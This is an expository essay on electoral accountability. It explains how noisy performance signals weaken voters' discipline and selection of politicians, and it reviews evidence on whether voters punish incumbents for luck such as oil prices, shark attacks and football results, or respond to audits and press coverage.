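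When the condition holds, there is one equilibrium in which every incumbent always works and another in which shirking keeps recurring forever. In the second, opportunists sometimes shirk in their first term, and voters remove anyone who fails after an earlier pass. Even a hard worker eventually fails, so good politicians lose office too. Voters remove incumbents whose records make them look better than a newcomer because they correctly expect an opportunist with such a record to shirk, and this expectation sustains the cycle.

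When the condition fails, every equilibrium eventually leads to a good politician whom voters keep in office permanently.

An opportunist cannot stay in office forever. Voters replace him if they become certain that he is an opportunist who shirks, so he would have to work so consistently that they could not tell him from a good politician. But he works only because he fears removal, so he would not keep working that consistently once removal was no longer a danger.

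A good politician, by contrast, has some chance of staying in office forever. Newcomers sometimes shirk, so voters always prefer an incumbent with a good enough reputation to a newcomer. A good politician may reach that reputation and never fall below it. Voters can keep electing newcomers without limit, so they eventually find a politician who stays for good.

Elections guarantee good selection because they cannot discipline opportunists into working all the time. If they could, an opportunist would never reveal himself, and voters would have no strong reason to keep a good politician.

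### What the guarantee requires

The proof requires the signal to carry only a little information, but how long voters wait depends heavily on how much it carries. Suppose again that κ = 0.6 and δ = 0.8, with a signal that is right 60 percent of the time and a negligible cost of replacing the incumbent. In one equilibrium, opportunists always shirk, and voters keep an incumbent until her fails first outnumber her passes. A good politician has a one in three chance of never being removed, and politicians who are removed last five terms on average. The table shows the average number of terms before a lasting good politician takes office.

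| Share of good politicians in the pool | Signal right 60% of the time | Signal right 51% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 terms | 2,500 terms |
| 5% | 295 terms | 25,450 terms |

With four-year terms, the shortest wait in the table is a century and the longest is about 100,000 years. For practical purposes, a signal that is barely better than chance is hardly better than none. Small losses from replacing a politician also matter more when the signal is weak. If the signal is right 51 percent of the time and 5 percent of the pool are good, one fail reduces a newcomer's chance of being good from 5 percent to 4.8. A voter who loses even a little from a change of government would not act on that fail.

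The pool must also contain some good politicians. Kartik and colleagues show that without them there is always an equilibrium in which every incumbent shirks forever, however good the signal. Adding politicians who never work does not change the long-run result, because voters eventually remove them too. If good politicians are scarce and discipline fails, newcomers are almost certain to shirk, so any single replacement looks pointless. Voters then replace an incumbent only when the incumbent's record suggests even less effort than they expect from a newcomer.

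All of these models assume that voters know what share of politicians are good. Lockwood and Le (2026), in *Trust in Political Institutions and Electoral Accountability*, drop this assumption and find that uncertainty about this share weakens both discipline and selection. Suppose a voter treats every share as equally likely, so that she gives any unknown politician a one-half chance of being good. If she then sees conduct that proves the incumbent is good, she also becomes more optimistic about politicians in general, and her estimate for an unknown challenger rises from one half to two thirds. The incumbent's lead over the challenger is therefore one third, when it would have been one half if she had known that half of politicians were good. Bad conduct likewise hurts an incumbent less, because voters conclude that the others are probably bad too.

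The long-run guarantee in the model of Kartik and colleagues relies on removal working every time and bringing in someone new. A politician who loses a vote leaves at once and never returns, and her successor is drawn independently from an unlimited pool. Kartik and colleagues have not proved that the guarantee holds if voters can bring back former incumbents. If the pool were limited, at least one of its members would have to be good. If an incumbent could choose her own successor, or a party always nominated the same kind of candidate, removing a bad politician would no longer give voters a fresh chance of a good one.

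Good politicians also retire and die. Kartik and colleagues show that when discipline fails and every incumbent may leave for such reasons, no equilibrium ends in permanent good conduct. Voters have to search again each time they lose a good politician. They still do well if good incumbents last much longer than the search takes, but few careers last 25 terms, and none lasts 295. The guarantee applies more naturally to a party or another institution that can keep its character for generations.

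Finally, the model assumes that a long search does no permanent harm. When an incumbent shirks, voters lose only that term's effort, and the next incumbent starts with the same powers and problems. If an opportunist could use her time in office to deplete the country's wealth, weaken the signal or make herself harder to remove, finding a good politician later would not restore what voters had lost.

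## How noise weakens discipline and selection

Wages, hospital waiting times and crime rates come in degrees, and luck can move them a little or a lot. A signal that is simply right or wrong, like the passes and fails in the model of Kartik and colleagues, hides this difference. To work out how much control survives a given amount of luck, economists usually write the outcome as a sum:

y = a + θ + ε

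Here a is the incumbent's effort, θ is her type, meaning her ability, and ε is noise. Ability follows a bell curve with average m and standard deviation σθ, so about two thirds of politicians are within σθ of the average. Noise is independent of effort and ability, and follows a bell curve with average zero and standard deviation σε. Voters see only the total, y.

The harmful noise, ε, is unmeasurable luck in the result that most voters see. It excludes measurable luck, such as a storm that does a known amount of damage, and mistakes that each voter makes separately, which largely cancel out in a big electorate. The harm depends on the size of ε relative to the spread of ability, σε/σθ.

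### Working hard to look able

Bengt Holmström used this setup in a 1999 paper to explain why managers work hard without bonuses. Good results make them look able, which raises their later pay. Economists call this motive *career concerns*. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, and later Ashworth, applied it to elections. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, by Alesina and Tabellini, gives a compact version.

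1. The incumbent chooses her effort without knowing her own ability. Effort is a burden to her, C(a), which rises more and more steeply.
2. Voters see y. They know how much effort to expect, a*, and subtract it.
3. They re-elect her if what remains is at least m, the ability of an average challenger. The cutoff is therefore m + a*.

Before she knows how the term will turn out, the incumbent's result follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(σθ² + σε²). If she works as hard as voters expect, the middle of the curve is exactly at the cutoff and she wins half the time. A little more effort moves the whole curve up, and the gain in her chance of winning equals the height of the curve at the cutoff, which is 0.399 divided by the standard deviation. She adds effort until the burden of one more unit, C′(a), equals what that unit wins her:

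C′(a) = B × 0.399/√(σθ² + σε²)

B is again the value of re-election. Voters expect the incumbent's effort and discount it, so she still wins only half the time. She has to make the effort anyway, because voters would mistake a lack of effort for a lack of talent.

Selection depends on noise in the same way. In Bonfiglioli and Gancia, *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, the same election raises the expected ability of the next term's officeholder above the average by

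σθ² × 0.399/√(σθ² + σε²).

The two formulas have the same denominator, so noise shrinks the incentive to work and the gain from selection by the same proportion. The share that remains is σθ/√(σθ² + σε²), which is also the correlation between ability and results.

Small amounts of noise weaken discipline and selection only slightly. When noise is half as large as the spread of ability, both are 89 percent as strong as they would be without noise. Once noise is much larger than the spread, doubling it roughly halves the strength of both.

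Noise weakens the incentives of appointed officials more than those of politicians. Alesina and Tabellini compare a politician with a bureaucrat, such as a central banker, who wants outsiders to think highly of her ability. Outsiders adjust their opinion only as far as the evidence justifies, so the share of her incentive that remains under noise is the square of the share the politician keeps. When the spread of the noise is three times the spread of ability, the politician keeps 32 percent of the original incentive and the bureaucrat keeps 10 percent. The politician keeps more because voters have only two choices, and when the candidates seem equally good, even slight evidence can change their vote.

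### When conduct is a yes-or-no choice

Effort in this model can fall gradually, but many decisions are binary, such as whether to take a bribe. Suppose good conduct raises the outcome by one unit, the spread of ability is also one unit, and misconduct brings the incumbent a private gain b worth a tenth of B. She behaves well only if the re-election gap is at least 0.1.

If voters expect good conduct, an incumbent who behaves well wins half the time. One who misbehaves wins only if ability and luck together make up for the missing unit. Without noise, this happens 16 percent of the time, so the gap between the two chances of winning is 0.34. Noise raises the misbehaving incumbent's chance and narrows the gap, which falls to 0.1 when noise is about 3.8 times the spread of ability. Beyond that, she misbehaves. The gap is the same if voters expect her to misbehave, so their expectations make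 no difference here.

| Noise as a multiple of the spread of ability | Share of the noise-free incentive and selection gain that remains | Chance that a re-elected incumbent is better than average | Re-election gap in the yes-or-no example | Good conduct if b/B = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.34 | Yes |
| 1 | 71% | 75% | 0.26 | Yes |
| 3 | 32% | 60% | 0.12 | Yes |
| 10 | 10% | 53% | 0.04 | No |

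In the yes-or-no example, noise three times the spread of ability does not weaken discipline, but it removes two thirds of the gain from selection. Slightly more noise eliminates discipline. Reducing noise from ten times the spread to five times therefore helps voters select slightly better politicians but does not change the incumbent's conduct.

The sudden drop applies to a single incumbent facing a given temptation. Because temptations vary, the share of incumbents who behave well again declines gradually as noise grows. If b/B is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.4, about 85 percent behave well without noise, 65 percent when noise equals the spread of ability, 31 percent when it is three times that spread and 10 percent when it is ten times. Except in the case without noise, these shares are close to the smooth model's.

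### Is a weak signal better than none?

In this model, a weak signal improves selection, though often only slightly. When noise is ten times the spread of ability, a re-elected incumbent is better than average 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if voters tossed a coin.

As noise grows, the incumbent's effort fades gradually toward zero only if the first bit of effort is almost no burden. Suppose B is 2, ability has a spread of 1, and each unit of effort, even the first, carries a burden of at least 0.1. She then makes no effort once noise exceeds about eight times that spread. Heinsalu (2018) identifies the opposite case in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, a note that corrects some of Holmström's algebra without changing his main results. If people do not mind working up to a certain amount, they need no incentive to do that much, and they keep doing it however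 noisy the results are.

A larger reward for re-election can make up for a weak signal. With noise at ten times the spread, the incumbent in the yes-or-no example behaves well if re-election is worth about 25 times what she could gain from misconduct, compared with about 3 times without noise. Bonfiglioli and Gancia likewise find that the best level of reward for politicians rises with noise. Rewards that large may be hard to provide, and they make hiding bad results more tempting.

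Letting voters see an incumbent's effort can weaken her incentive to work. Bonfiglioli and Gancia consider voters who sometimes see effort directly. When judging her ability, those voters subtract the effort she actually made from her results, instead of the effort they expected, so working harder no longer makes her look abler. An even chance that a majority of voters will see her effort halves her incentive to work. In Ferejohn's model, by contrast, voters get much more when they can tell how hard the incumbent worked, because they use what they see to carry out a threat to remove her. Bonfiglioli and Gancia's voters only want the abler candidate, so they do not reward past effort.

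### Incumbents who are ahead or behind

Now suppose the race isn't even, and voters already think the incumbent is better than the challenger by half the spread of ability. If noise is three times the spread, voters should change their estimate of her ability by only a tenth of the gap between her results and what they expected. To lose her lead, she would have to do worse than expected by five times the spread, which happens about 6 percent of the time. If noise is ten times the spread, she would have to do worse than expected by about fifty times the spread, which has a chance of less than one in a million.

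Her incentive to work falls along with the chance that results will matter. Without noise, it is 88 percent of that of an incumbent in an even race. It falls to 55 percent when noise equals the spread, 9 percent when noise is three times the spread, and practically zero at ten times. An incumbent who is behind by the same amount has the same incentive. So the 10 percent in the table is a best case, possible only in an even race. A weak signal can discipline an incumbent only if voters have almost no other reason to prefer one candidate.

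But more noise can sometimes strengthen discipline, for example when voters keep a fixed cutoff out of habit. Suppose the incumbent's results normally exceed the cutoff by three times the spread of ability. Without noise she is almost certain to pass, so one more unit of effort is worth only 0.004B to her. If the spread of the noise is three times that of ability, she could easily fail through bad luck, and the same unit is worth 0.08B. More noise strengthens the incentive when the expected result is more than one standard deviation of y above or below a fixed cutoff.

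Noise can also widen the re-election gap between well-behaved and misbehaving incumbents when voters adjust their cutoff sensibly, if conduct has a very large effect on results. Suppose again that the incumbent is ahead by half the spread of ability, and that misconduct lowers the outcome by five times the spread. Without noise, voters always catch misconduct, but they also remove well-behaved incumbents who turn out to be less able than the challenger, so the gap is 0.69. When noise is one and a half times the spread, voters rely more on their earlier good opinion of the incumbent. Well-behaved incumbents then lose less often, while those who misbehave still almost always lose, and the gap rises to 0.79.

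### When a strong incentive is harmful

The desire to look able also tempts an incumbent to neglect the future. In Bonfiglioli and Gancia's model, she can spend public money on long-term policies, which lower this term's result and raise the next one. Voters do not see how much she spends this way. They would want her to invest as long as each unit spent returns at least one unit in discounted benefits. She asks for more, because every unit also reduces her chance of re-election. The return she requires is

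1 + B × 0.399/√(σθ² + σε²).

With B = 2 and a spread of ability of 1, the incumbent rejects projects that return less than 1.80 per unit when there is no noise, but only those that return less than 1.25 when noise is three times the spread. The same term drives her to work harder and to neglect the future, so noise weakens both incentives. Bonfiglioli and Gancia show that noise can leave voters better off on balance if long-term policies matter more to them than effort and selection. Past a certain point, though, more noise always makes voters worse off, because they lose the benefits of effort and selection and there is little short-sightedness left to reduce.

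They also found that in 20 rich countries between 1975 and 2000, governments cut their deficits more after five years of unstable output. After a rise of one percentage point in their measure of instability, the yearly change in the deficit improved by about 0.35 percent of GDP. This fits the model but supports it only weakly. Their measure tracks the economy, not what voters know, and governments may cut deficits in unstable times because lenders demand it.

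### Averaging over time

Luck tends to cancel out over repeated results. If noise is three times the spread of ability in each term, the average of nine terms has noise equal to the spread, and selection based on that average achieves 71 percent of the possible gain, compared with 32 percent for a single term. If noise is ten times the spread, reaching 71 percent takes a hundred terms. Averaging also reduces noise within a term. The average of sixteen quarterly figures with independent errors has a quarter as much noise as one figure, but real figures are rarely independent, because a recession or a war can affect many quarters in a row. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, voters who patiently replace politicians eventually find a good one even when monitoring is weak, but the search can take centuries.

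Repetition can also preserve the incentive to work. In Holmström's full model, a manager's ability drifts a little each period, and an employer pays her what her record suggests she will produce. Under Heinsalu's corrected conditions for her effort, a manager who values next period's pay at 0.9 of this period's keeps, in the steady state, 80 percent of the incentive she would have without noise when the noise is three times as large as the typical drift in ability, and about half when it is ten times as large. Noisy results make the employer slow to change his opinion, so a reputation earned by extra work lasts longer, and a patient manager eventually gets most of her reward.

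Politicians benefit less from this, because they may lose office before they benefit from their reputation. If the manager had only an even chance of keeping her job each period, noise ten times the drift would leave about 16 percent of her incentive. This calculation is crude, because a politician's chance of staying in office depends on her results, but it shows why long careers matter. Long careers can also weaken effort, because voters may have to reward a good record with job security. In *Optimal Political Career Dynamics* (Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos 2021), effort tends to decline with time in office under the rule that is best for voters. So the long record that makes voters' judgment more accurate may come mostly from years when the incumbent had less reason to work.

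### Comparing neighbors

Voters can also remove some of the noise by comparing their own results with those of similar places. If a recession hits every state in a region, voters can still judge a governor by whether their state shrinks more or less than its neighbors. Economists call this *yardstick competition*. In Besley and Case (1995), *Incumbent Behavior*, voters make such comparisons because they don't know what their own government could have achieved, and this makes incumbents care what other incumbents are doing.

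The value of comparing states depends on how much of the luck they share. Suppose noise is three times the spread of ability, and eight ninths of its variance (the square of its standard deviation) comes from shocks that affect all the states equally, while the rest is local. If voters see only their own state's result, incumbents have 32 percent of the incentive they would have without noise. If voters also see one neighboring state's result and give it the proper weight, this rises to 53 percent. The neighbor's result is an imperfect measure of the shared shock because it also reflects the neighbor's own politician and local luck. With four neighbors the incentive is 64 percent, and it approaches 71 percent as the number of neighbors grows. It cannot go higher because comparison does not remove local luck. The gain from selection improves by the same proportions.

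Comparing places helps voters less when the places have less in common. It can also hide the low ability that voters are trying to detect. If one party governs all the states and nominates equally poor candidates everywhere, comparing states cancels out the effect of their low ability, just as it cancels out a shared recession. Incumbents could also agree not to outdo one another.

Besley and Case tested the theory on American states between 1960 and 1988. In an earlier draft, also called *Incumbent Behavior*, Besley and Case (1992) report that taxes in neighboring states affected both an incumbent's chance of re-election and the taxes she set. The effect on re-election is stronger evidence for the theory, because states may also match each other's taxes for fear of losing businesses and residents.

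### Voters who choose their own news

All of these calculations assume that voters see the same result. In practice, voters get much of their information from news sources they choose, which may fail them in different ways. In *Electoral Accountability and Selection with Personalized Information Aggregation*, Li and Hu (2022) study voters with limited attention who pick the news most useful to them.

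Voters fall into three groups: the incumbent's partisans, the challenger's partisans and centrists. The incumbent has performed either well or badly. Voters cannot study the full record, so each group chooses a source that in effect recommends a candidate. A partisan could vote for her own party without following the news, so news is worth her attention only if it sometimes changes her mind. Her best source therefore usually endorses her own party but on rare occasions gives her a very strong reason to desert it. Stronger partisans choose more one-sided sources, which makes each of them a worse judge of the incumbent.

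The electorate as a whole can still become a better judge. If the centrists are less than half of the electorate, Li and Hu show that the difference between the incumbent's chance of winning after a good performance and after a bad one is

P₁ + D × P₀.

P₁ is how much more likely each partisan group is to vote for the incumbent after a good performance than after a bad one, P₀ is the same difference for the centrists, and D is how often the two partisan groups disagree, which leaves the centrists to decide. Suppose mild partisans of either side vote for the incumbent with probability 0.7 after a good performance and 0.3 after a bad one. If they become as partisan as the model allows but pay the same attention, the incumbent's partisans support her with probability 1 after a good performance and 0.72 after a bad one, while the challenger's partisans support her with probability 0.28 and 0.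 P₁ falls from 0.40 to 0.28, but D rises from 0.42 to 0.72.

The overall effect of stronger partisanship depends on the centrists. If they are attentive and P₀ is 0.6, it raises the difference from 0.65 to 0.71. If they pay little attention and P₀ is 0.2, it lowers the difference from 0.48 to 0.42. Li and Hu conclude that giving partisans balanced news could weaken accountability, but this holds only where centrists are good judges and often decide elections.

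Their incumbents also either make an effort or don't, so the difference has to exceed a threshold before able incumbents make one. Below that threshold, voters can't select for ability either, because ability affects results in this model only through effort, and able incumbents who make no effort get the same results as everyone else.

Li and Hu add that a suitable correlation between the groups' sources never weakens this kind of control and sometimes strengthens it, but other correlations can weaken it. Suppose all three groups have sources that are right 70 percent of the time. If the sources' mistakes are independent, the difference is 0.57. If all three groups use the same source, the difference falls to 0.40. If no two sources were ever wrong at the same time, the majority would always be right and the difference would be 1. News organizations could hardly arrange that, since none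 of them knows when the others will be wrong, but the closer they come to it, the less their individual errors matter.

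## Evidence on luck, information and conduct in office

In the models, luck weakens discipline and selection only when voters mistake it for conduct or ability. Researchers have tested how well real voters avoid this mistake by checking whether incumbents gained or lost votes after events that no incumbent could have caused.

### Oil prices and the world economy

American governors don't control the price of oil, but a rise in the price enriches some states and hurts others. *Are Voters Rational?* (Wolfers 2002) found that voters in oil-producing states tend to re-elect their governors when the price rises and remove them when it falls. Yet voters do compare their state's economy with the nation's, much as voters in Besley and Case's study compare taxes across states. *Oil prices may make US voters swing* (Leigh and Wolfers 2002), a newspaper article about every governor's race since the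 Second World War, reports no general tendency to punish governors in a national downturn, when voters seem to blame Washington instead.

Wolfers found an exception in states whose economies follow the national cycle especially closely, where voters re-elect governors in booms and remove them in recessions. Voters could produce this pattern by comparing their state's growth with national growth without allowing for the state's greater sensitivity to the cycle. Suppose a recession takes 2 percentage points off national growth and 3 off growth in a state that makes cars. Voters who subtract the national figure blame their governor for the remaining point, although the recession caused all three.

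Voters may also give less weight to the economy where it is a poor signal of an incumbent's performance. In *Economic Geography and Economic Voting*, Ebeid and Rodden reasoned that this is true for governors of states that depend on farming and natural resources, where weather and commodity prices drive growth. They found a weaker link between the economy and the governor's vote in those states. This doesn't contradict Wolfers, since voters can discount the economy in general and still give the governor some credit for an oil boom.

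Comparisons between countries are less favorable to voters. Leigh (2004), in *Does the World Economy Swing National Elections?*, studied 268 democratic elections between 1978 and 1999. He split each country's growth into world growth, which he called luck, and the country's growth relative to the world's, which he called competence. An extra point of world growth raised the incumbent's chance of re-election by 9 percent, while an extra point of relative growth raised it by only 4 percent. The published version (2009) also found that world growth had the larger effect.

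Ignorance of the world economy would not explain this result by itself, because voters who looked only at total growth would reward world growth and relative growth equally. Part of the explanation may be that relative growth also includes plenty of luck, such as a local harvest, so voters have some reason to treat it cautiously. The comparison also depends on whether it is made per percentage point or per typical change. If national growth typically differs from world growth by twice as many points as world growth differs from its own average, typical changes in the two have about the same effect on elections. Even then, luck would matter as much as the part of growth that might reflect good government.

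Voters rewarded competence more in richer and better-educated countries. Leigh's earlier version also linked newspaper reading to smaller rewards for luck and television viewing to smaller rewards for competence. These are correlations between countries that differ in many other ways.

The problem is probably worst where world prices dominate the economy. Carlos Andrés Pérez governed Venezuela during the oil boom of the 1970s, left office popular and won again a decade later by promising to bring back the good times. Oil prices were very low by then, and he was out of office before his second term ended. Daniela Campello and Cesar Zucco tell this story in *Representation in Volatile Economies*, the draft introduction to a book on such countries.

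In *Presidential success and the world economy* (2016), Campello and Zucco combined commodity prices and international interest rates into an index of good times and used it to predict presidents' success in Latin America. The index predicted re-election only in the ten countries, out of eighteen, that export commodities and rely on foreign capital. It also predicted the president's popularity in Brazil, one of the ten, but not in Mexico, which is outside that group.

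In *The World Economy, Political Control, and Presidential Success* (2019), Carlin and Hellwig object that this grouping is fixed, although several of the countries changed a great deal between 1980 and 2012. They classify governments by economic policy instead, and argue that voters hold presidents more responsible when the state intervenes heavily in the economy. This would be sensible, since a president with more control over the economy is more responsible for how it performs. But even an interventionist president doesn't set the world price of copper, so the finding only partly answers Campello and Zucco.

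Carlin and Hellwig's criticism of the measure of merit seems stronger. Campello and Zucco counted any growth that their index didn't explain as the president's merit, and found that it did not help presidents win re-election. But that growth also reflects private business decisions, court rulings and the demands of foreign lenders, so this finding is weak evidence that voters ignore competence.

In their introduction, Campello and Zucco say that economic outcomes vary at least ten times as much in developing countries as in rich ones. If luck varied ten times as much as ability, the formula for noise would leave only a tenth of the incentive. Their survey experiments suggest that telling voters about world conditions helps only a little, and only with politically sophisticated people. They put more hope in budget rules that save money from booms for the next bust, because steadier results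 would make voters' judgments more accurate.

Rich countries are affected too. In *Reversal of Fortune for Political Incumbents*, Arezki, Djankov and colleagues (2021) examined 198 national elections in 48 democracies. They found that rising oil prices reduce incumbents' chances of re-election in developed countries that import oil, by slowing the growth of consumption.

### Sharks, droughts and football

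Oil prices at least affect the economy, which governments are supposed to manage. But *Blind Retrospection* (2004), by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, reported that voters also regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and shark attacks. Its most famous case is the New Jersey shore in July 1916, when sharks killed four people. Holidaymakers stayed away, leaving resorts with vacancy rates of 75 percent in high season. That November, President Woodrow Wilson did about 3 percentage points worse in the four shore counties than his 1912 result and the rest of the state would predict.

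Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, checked this result in four ways.

1. They collected all 97 fatal attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. An attack cost the president's party about half a point in the county where it happened, and this was too small to distinguish from zero.
2. They reran the 1916 comparison in 396 ways, changing which counties counted as affected, which to leave out and how to allow for party machines. In 74 percent of these versions, the result was not statistically significant.
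3. They looked at individual towns. Achen and Bartels had reported a drop of 12.8 points in the beach towns of one county, based on 14 towns. Adding a town they had left out by mistake reduced this to 5.6 points. In 67 towns across all four shore counties, there was no drop.
4. They compared coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 state elections where there had been no attack. A sound test should find a significant difference about 5 percent of the time. This one found a difference 27 percent of the time.

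In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (2018), Achen and Bartels reply that they never claimed that sharks affect elections in general. They argue that the 1916 attacks mattered because they ruined the season and people blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. They found no punishment at the polls in two other historical disasters for which nobody explicitly blamed the incumbent. They also argue that many of the 396 versions ignore history. One counts Hudson County's docks as beaches, and others include Essex County, whose Democratic boss had worked against Wilson in 1912 but no longer dominated the comparison in 1916. They add that Fowler and Hall misunderstood how the shore towns voted, and that correcting this restores the effect.

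Achen and Bartels are right that 97 mostly forgotten attacks are a poor test of a claim about one notorious summer. Their answer to the fourth check is less convincing. They say that coastal counties naturally differ from inland ones, and that Fowler and Hall never identify what else could have moved the shore vote in 1916. But if the coastal vote often shifts separately from the inland vote for many reasons, a 3-point drop in four coastal counties is not strong evidence that sharks caused it. Researchers are still studying the case, and *American Politics Research* published *Beaches or Boarding?*, on the attacks and tourism, in 2026.

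Achen and Bartels studied droughts and wet spells throughout the twentieth century and found that voters usually punished the president's party for them, though the size of the effect varied a lot. They once estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet.

College football has an advantage over the weather as a test, because a government has no duty to prepare for a lost game or help people recover from one. Using data from 1964 to 2006, Healy, Malhotra and Mo (2010) reported in *Irrelevant Events Affect Voters' Evaluations of Government Performance* that a win by the local college team in the ten days before an election gives the incumbent another 1.61 percentage points of the vote.

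Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes suspected that the apparent effect of college football on elections was a chance result. In *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, a post on the *Journal of Politics* blog, they explain the tests they published in 2015. If college football affected votes, the effect should be larger where people care more about the sport, in the team's home county, and when the incumbent is running for reelection. None of these predictions held, and professional football had no effect.

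Malhotra and Mo, with Matthew Graham and Gregory Huber, then repeated the football study with data up to 2016, along with the work on droughts and floods and an earlier study of tornadoes. *Irrelevant Events and Voting Behavior* concludes that each finding holds up well in some respects and poorly in others. The estimated effects of football became weaker but mostly kept the same sign.

The disagreement since then has been about what counts as new data. Most of the expanded sample comes from the original study, so it would tend to support the original result even if that result had been a fluke. When Fowler and Montagnes looked only at elections from 2007 onward, most estimates went in the opposite direction from the original result. In *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?*, Graham and colleagues reply that the elections of 1980 to 1984 are also new, because the original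 tests that adjusted for betting odds didn't cover them. When they count those years and give less weight to some overlapping tests, they find that the new data strengthen the result, though they agree that the original paper overstated it.

Fowler and Montagnes point out that the team itself labeled 1980 to 1984 "in-sample" in its study plan. They also note that an unusual run of luck in those years would affect the estimates with or without an adjustment for betting odds. Their argument seems stronger, so the football effect is probably smaller than 1.61 points and may be zero.

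Evidence from Ireland supports the view that irrelevant events do not sway voters. In *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, Müller and Kneafsey (2021) compared the results of general elections from 1922 to 2020 and local elections from 1942 to 2019 with those of Gaelic football and hurling matches. Irish people follow these sports avidly, and the county teams mostly correspond to constituencies. Wins and losses had no effect on the vote for incumbents or governing parties. People interviewed just after a match viewed the prime minister no differently from those interviewed just before.

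Laboratory experiments avoid the arguments about samples because the researchers control the luck. In *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz (2012) paid people to play a game in which a simulated official gave them money over a series of rounds. Players then decided whether to keep the official or take a new one. The researchers told them that every round counted equally and paid them accordingly, but winning or losing an unrelated lottery still influenced their decision. Players also gave too much weight to the last few rounds if they learned late that a vote was coming, or if the researchers' wording drew their attention to recent results.

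Participants made mistakes even though the task was simple and good judgment earned them money. But they were judging an anonymous official with no party, opponents or press coverage, and they had only one source of information. The lottery was also a large part of their experience during the game, whereas voters who see a football match also have years of experience of a government. The experiments show that the bias exists, but they are weak evidence of its size in a real election.

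### What the mistakes cost

Votes can shift after a disaster even if voters don't blame the government for the weather. Ashworth and colleagues' hurricane example shows how voters can learn something about the incumbent from an event that nobody caused. In *Make It Rain?* (2011), John Gasper and Andrew Reeves tested a similar idea using American county election results from 1970 to 2006. They found that voters punish presidents and governors for severe weather damage but respond much more strongly to what officials do afterward. When a president refuses a governor's request for disaster aid, the president loses votes and the governor gains them. So voters can tell which official did what, even when they also react to the damage itself.

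Indian voters also respond to both luck and conduct. *Do Natural Disasters Affect Voting Behavior?*, a study of floods in Croatia, cites a finding that India's governing coalitions lost 3.25 percentage points of the vote when rainfall was one standard deviation away from the ideal. The original study, by Shawn Cole, Andrew Healy and Eric Werker, found that governments that responded vigorously lost less. One problem with rewarding relief is that voters may not see what governments do to prevent disaster damage.

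Even if voters do reward incumbents for local football wins, those wins could decide an occasional election without noticeably changing how governors behave. Suppose the effect is as large as Healy, Malhotra and Mo first reported, and everything else makes incumbents' votes vary with a standard deviation of 8 points. In an even race, a win by the local team would then raise the incumbent's chance of re-election by about 8 percentage points. But she doesn't know in advance who will win the match, and the added luck increases the standard deviation of her vote only from 8 points to 8.04. The value to her of working harder therefore falls by only half a percent.

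Large shocks that the incumbent can see coming are much more damaging. Suppose an oil boom improves results by one standard deviation of the results voters normally see, and voters credit the incumbent with all of it. She then wins an otherwise even race about 84 percent of the time, and extra effort improves her chances about 39 percent less than it would without the boom. An equally large bust would weaken her incentive to make an effort just as much.

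The boom can also strengthen discipline. If the incumbent was one standard deviation behind, it makes the race even and extra effort about 65 percent more valuable to her. In *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, Scott Ashworth and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (2014) make the general point that better-informed or more rational voters choose better between the candidates in front of them, but politicians adjust to these voters and may behave worse. Irrational voting therefore harms selection but may strengthen or weaken discipline.

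By this argument, voters' mistakes don't necessarily mean that democracy has failed, but they may still do harm. A president in a commodity-exporting country is unlikely to be behind by exactly the amount needed for a boom to help, and even if one is, the next may not be. When luck has a large effect and voters don't discount it, the most likely result is weaker electoral control.

### Newspapers, test scores and audits

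Voters who can't see what an incumbent did may still be able to judge her if someone tells them. The effect of this information is hard to isolate because places with well-informed voters differ in other ways, such as wealth and education. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg 2010) avoids this problem for the US House of Representatives by using the mismatch between newspaper markets and congressional districts, which has little to do with the voters or the representative. Newspapers sell in cities and their surroundings, whose boundaries rarely match those of a district. A paper covers a representative closely if most of its readers live in her district, but has less reason to cover any one representative if its readers are spread over many districts.

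Where the match was poor, voters were less likely to recall their representative's name and less able to rate him. Representatives with less coverage appeared less often as witnesses at congressional hearings and were less likely to vote against their party. Their areas also received less federal spending. This is some of the best evidence that information affects conduct as well as opinion. However, federal money for one district isn't always good for voters elsewhere.

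Christopher Berry and William Howell (2007), in *Accountability and Local Elections*, studied school boards in South Carolina, where voters could judge incumbents by pupils' test scores. In 2000, incumbents did about 3 percentage points better where scores had improved a lot (the 75th percentile of changes) than where they had fallen (the 25th). In 2002 and 2004, Berry and Howell found no such relationship. The state still published the scores, but the press paid them much less attention than in 2000. The results show that voters may ignore a published measure they had used two years earlier, but three elections can't show that press coverage made the difference, since other things changed too, including federal education policy.

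Brazil provides a cleaner comparison. In 2003, the federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery, auditing how they had spent federal money and publishing the results. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compares 373 municipalities whose mayors could run again in 2004, some with audits published before the election and others only afterward. Among mayors with two recorded violations, publication before the vote reduced the chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. In places with a local radio station, the reduction was about 11 points, and publication helped mayors with no recorded violations.

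Publication adds 0.07 to the re-election gap that voters' other information already provides. It therefore deters only mayors for whom corruption was previously worthwhile by a margin of up to 7 percent of the value of another term. The lottery makes the main comparison reliable, but Grossman, Humphreys and Mueller (2019) point out in *Information and electoral accountability* that it didn't assign the radio stations. Towns with radio may have voters who care more about corruption.

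Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) studied the program again in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* and found that a past audit reduces later corruption by 8 percent. Most of this reduction seems to come from the fear of prosecution and other consequences outside elections, so an audit can improve conduct without voters doing much.

### Telling voters directly

Grossman and colleagues describe several attempts to improve elections by giving voters information. In Indian slums, newspapers with report cards on politicians helped the better performers. In Mexico, leaflets about corruption reduced both the incumbent party's votes and turnout, so challengers didn't gain. Ugandan researchers ran a five-year program of scorecards on members of parliament, but it didn't lead voters to re-elect the better ones.

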